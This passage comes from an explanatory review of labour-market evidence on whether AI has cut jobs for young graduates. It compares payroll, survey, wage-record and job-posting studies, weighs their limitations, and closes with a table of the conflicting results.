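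Frank and colleagues also studied graduates, using 10.6 million LinkedIn profiles from the classes of 2017 to 2024. Graduates from 2021 onward entered AI-exposed jobs at lower rates than earlier classes, and the shortfall began months, in some cases a year, before ChatGPT's release. Graduates who went into exposed jobs used to find work faster than classmates who took other jobs, but that advantage has narrowed. In the full sample it reversed, partly because recent classes could be followed for less time.

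Frank and colleagues' measure based on course syllabi gives a more favorable result. After ChatGPT's release, graduates whose courses overlapped more with the abilities of language models had shorter job searches, and those who entered highly exposed occupations also earned more in their first job. This is hard to reconcile with the losses Orr and colleagues found. But Frank and colleagues left out graduates who had found no job within three years, and their pay figures are model estimates based partly on job titles. Fewer graduates were also entering exposed jobs, so those who did may have been unusually strong candidates. Orr and colleagues have the better evidence on how graduates fared overall, but the syllabus results suggest that employers still valued coursework that overlaps with language models' abilities in the people they hired.

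### Sectors and occupations

Raderman also compared other sectors with a group in which more than 10 percent of employers used AI in early 2025, including finance, information and education. Employment of young graduates in this group had been falling behind other sectors for four years before ChatGPT's release, but kept pace afterward. Young graduates lost jobs in information and professional services, but gained them in finance and education, which also use AI heavily.

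Data for sectors this broad can hide changes within them. If a bank offsets a drop in junior analyst hires with more branch advisers, its total hiring would not change. Similarly, a school district's use of AI in its office is not evidence about its demand for teachers.

The Economic Policy Institute scored occupations by their exposure to AI, using an index that combines six published measures and sets the average occupation at zero. Young graduates work in more exposed jobs, which score 1.00 on average, compared with −0.61 for young people without degrees. Yet unemployment has risen by similar amounts in both groups over the last two to three years. The Institute concludes that AI is unlikely to be driving the weak job market.

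This is a good objection to blaming AI for the whole rise, but it assumes that young people without degrees would have done as well as graduates if not for AI. They might have had separate problems, such as weak hiring in shops and restaurants, that happened to be about as large as AI's effect on graduates.

The Institute's other, weaker argument is that 85 percent of young graduates work in four broad groups of occupations that have grown since 2023. The fastest-growing group, services, includes many jobs that do not need a degree. The growth figures also cover workers of all ages, so they cannot test the payroll study's finding that experienced people gained jobs in exposed occupations while beginners lost them.

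### Employers' records and job advertisements

The best support for the payroll result comes from the wage reports that American employers send to state agencies every quarter. These reports avoid the main doubt about the ADP records, which cover only one payroll company's clients. In *You're (not) Hired*, Tucker of the Census Bureau used them to follow workers aged 22 to 24 in each detailed industry and state. In the fifth of these industry-state groups most exposed to AI, their employment fell by 12 percent in the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, while employment in less exposed industries was stable. Most of the fall came from reduced hiring. Higher exposure went with larger losses within most sectors, so the result does not depend only on technology firms.

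The hiring rate had largely recovered by early 2025, but the number of jobs had not. Suppose an industry employs 1,000 young people and hires 100 a year, a rate of 10 percent. If hires fall to 88, the rate drops to 8.8 percent. Once employment has shrunk to 880, the same 88 hires are 10 percent again. The recovered rate therefore does not mean beginners were getting as many jobs as before.

These records appear with a delay of four to six months, and they show which industry people work in but not their occupation, as Equitable Growth, a Washington research organization, notes. A hospital's nurses and billing clerks therefore get the same exposure score. An industry comparison also picks up the effects of anything that hurt office-based industries as a whole, which may be one reason Tucker's 12 percent is so much larger than the gap between occupations in the American Community Survey. Tucker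 estimates that interest rate changes could account for up to a quarter of the relative fall in young people's employment, and finds some evidence that trends had already shifted around the start of the pandemic.

Job advertisements also suggest reduced demand in AI-exposed occupations. In *Job postings show early signs of AI automation impact*, Dodini and Smith analyzed millions of Texas advertisements for the Dallas Fed. They scored occupations by the tasks people hand over to Claude and compared jobs only within the same industry. By early 2025, advertisements had fallen about 8 percent more for occupations with a 10-point higher share of automatable tasks. They found similar results in national data.

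A 10-point difference is large, though, since the average is only about 4 percent. Dodini and Smith put the effect on all Texas advertisements at 1.8 percent in 2024 and 2.6 percent in 2025. Comparing jobs within industries also does not remove the effect of the end of the pandemic hiring boom, when firms of many kinds stopped recruiting programmers. Dodini and Smith add that Texas administrative records suggest AI has affected recent graduates' employment and earnings. A companion article, *AI plays a role in weak labor market for college graduates* (Smith, 2026), likewise concludes that AI has reduced demand for work it can do more efficiently than people.

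NPR's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026) describes a study of more than 21,000 American firms by the finance company Ramp and the workforce data firm Revelio Labs. At the firms that spent most on AI, the number of entry-level employees grew by 12 percent in the two years after adoption. The economist Anders Humlum sees this as evidence against the fear that AI destroys entry-level jobs. But firms that were already growing may have bought more AI, and their competitors may have lost junior staff. Across industries, Goldman Sachs finds a slight positive correlation between AI adoption and unemployment among workers under 30, according to Fortune (2026).

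### Where the results conflict

The next table puts the main results side by side.

| Data set | Group | Outcome | Period | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADP payroll records | Ages 22–25 | Employment growth, most minus least exposed jobs | 2022–2024 | −13.2 points |
| American Community Survey | Ages 22–25 | The same | 2022–2024 | −2.2 points (−5.5 to +1.1) |
| Current Population Survey | Ages 20–24 | Share working in the most exposed third of jobs | November 2022 to September 2025 | 16.4% to 15.5% |
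| Current Population Survey | Graduates aged 22–25 | Unemployment rate | Summers of 2022–2026 | No significant rise |
| State benefit records | All ages | Risk of drawing benefits in exposed jobs | January 2015 to October 2025 | Rose from early 2022, then level |
| California benefit claims | All ages | New claims from exposed jobs | January 2019 to May 2026 | No rise statewide, a rise among graduates |
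| Employers' wage reports | Ages 22–24 | Employment in the most exposed industries | Ten quarters after ChatGPT's release | −12% |
| Graduate outcomes data | New graduates, most exposed majors | Employment and earnings | Before and after late 2022 | −5 points and −13% |
| Unemployment by major | Graduates aged 22–27 | Unemployment rate | 2017–18 to 2023 | No consistent link |
| Texas job advertisements | All occupations | Advertisements, per 10 points of exposure | Late 2022 to early 2025 | About −8% |

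Studies that count jobs, hires or job advertisements mostly find a decline in work exposed to AI, while studies of unemployment and benefit claims mostly find little. Both can be right, because a graduate who misses out on an exposed job may take a different kind of job or stop looking. Losses concentrated in a few majors also look smaller when averaged across all graduates. If employment falls 5 percentage points in the most exposed fifth of a graduating class and does not change in the rest, it falls 1 point for the whole class, which a study the size of Fairlie and Wu's would probably miss.

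Differences in outcome and precision cannot reconcile the payroll records with the American Community Survey or settle when the trouble began. Frank and colleagues date it to early 2022 or before, but Tucker finds that hiring of young workers fell abruptly around ChatGPT's release, even compared with older workers in the same industries. An AI effect that early would have to come mostly from employers who expected to need fewer beginners. Frank and colleagues cite an experiment that makes this less likely. Employers who were shown evidence of what AI could do raised their estimates of how much office work it could automate, but did not change their hiring plans to match. Yet Tucker finds no evidence that interest rates explain the sudden drop in hiring either.
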